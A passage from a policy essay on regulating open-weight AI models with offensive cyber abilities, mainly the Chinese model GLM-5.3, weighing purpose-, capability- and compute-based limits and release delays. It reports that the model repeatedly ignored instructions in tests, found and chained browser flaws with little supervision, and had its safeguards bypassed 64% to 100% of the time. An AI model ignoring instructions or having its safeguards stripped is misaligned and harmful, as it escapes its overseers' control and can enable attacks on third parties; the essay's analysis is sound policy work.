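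Z.ai and Anthropic both have an interest in these results. Z.ai benefits from a high score. Anthropic sells closed models and had justified restricting Mythos Preview by predicting that others would catch up. However, other testers, including CAISI, broadly support the results. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3's ability to develop exploits was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

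The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on a harder task, multi-stage attacks. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the model completed 3 of 13 scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions. A military commander would have good reason to worry about that, since an attack that spreads beyond its target can start a wider conflict.

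Vonk also describes a less formal experiment in which an Anthropic researcher had GLM-5.3 examine a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of supervision. The model found several unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Both the browser's developer and an intelligence agency would want this result, the developer to fix the flaws and the agency to read the files.

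### Purpose, capability and timing

A rule based on purpose would not cover GLM-5.3, because Z.ai is a civilian company that advertised it as a coding model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. Calling this ability "emergent" is therefore somewhat misleading, but the training does not show a military purpose, because a model needs the same training to help customers find flaws in their own software.

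Recent attacks on South Korean banks show how little adaptation may be necessary. The House Homeland Security Committee, citing public reports, says the attacker used a Chinese open-source penetration-testing tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Penetration testers break into a client's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses. The attacker could use such a tool because breaking in without permission involves much the same technical work.

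A rule based on capability works better here. It would flag GLM-5.3 but not ChatBIT or EdgeRunner 20B, which matches what the models could do. It also suits open-weight models because a foreign government can download and test them without sending inspectors. The detection and disclosure problems that Vaynman and Volpe describe largely disappear for published models but remain for unpublished ones, including the versions that armed forces adapt in secret.

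The rule would still be hard to write. Anthropic says that no public exploit benchmark was difficult enough to measure the full extent of Mythos Preview's abilities when the company first tested it, so a limit based on existing tests would soon have been out of date. Computing power is easier to measure but a poor substitute. Noze quotes Z.ai as saying that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training. A limit on pretraining computation would not have distinguished between the two models.

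A capability limit would also miss weak models used for important tasks. A model that assigns targets too aggressively, as PLA researchers said DeepSeek sometimes did, could get people killed while staying well below a limit designed for cyberweapons or nuclear forces. For that kind of danger, how the armed forces use a model matters more than its test scores.

The biggest difficulty is timing, because a model cannot be recalled if it is tested only after its release. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights and gave selected partners access first. Gabriel Wagner of the consultancy Concordia AI told the reporters Baptista and Chen that he knew of no Chinese laboratory that had previously justified such a delay publicly on safety grounds. Z.ai also described systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, and training to make it refuse malicious tasks. Anyone who runs the model can leave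 out the separate screening and monitoring. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, and Vonk estimates that removing its restraints costs about $1,200.

A delay can still be useful. Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before comparable models became widely available. But such delays are short. The British government's AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best models released four months earlier. In 2025 it had estimated that open-weight models lagged by 6 to 10 months. It cautioned that these findings could not be used to predict whether open models would match the jump made by Mythos Preview, but GLM-5.3 then roughly matched it within about five months.

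A delay also does not protect against anyone who gets the model early. The House committees reported visits to Zhipu by the PLA cyber unit, the latest in August 2026, the same month GLM-5.3 was announced. No public evidence connects that visit to the announcement, but a foreign government relying on the delay could not rule out a connection.
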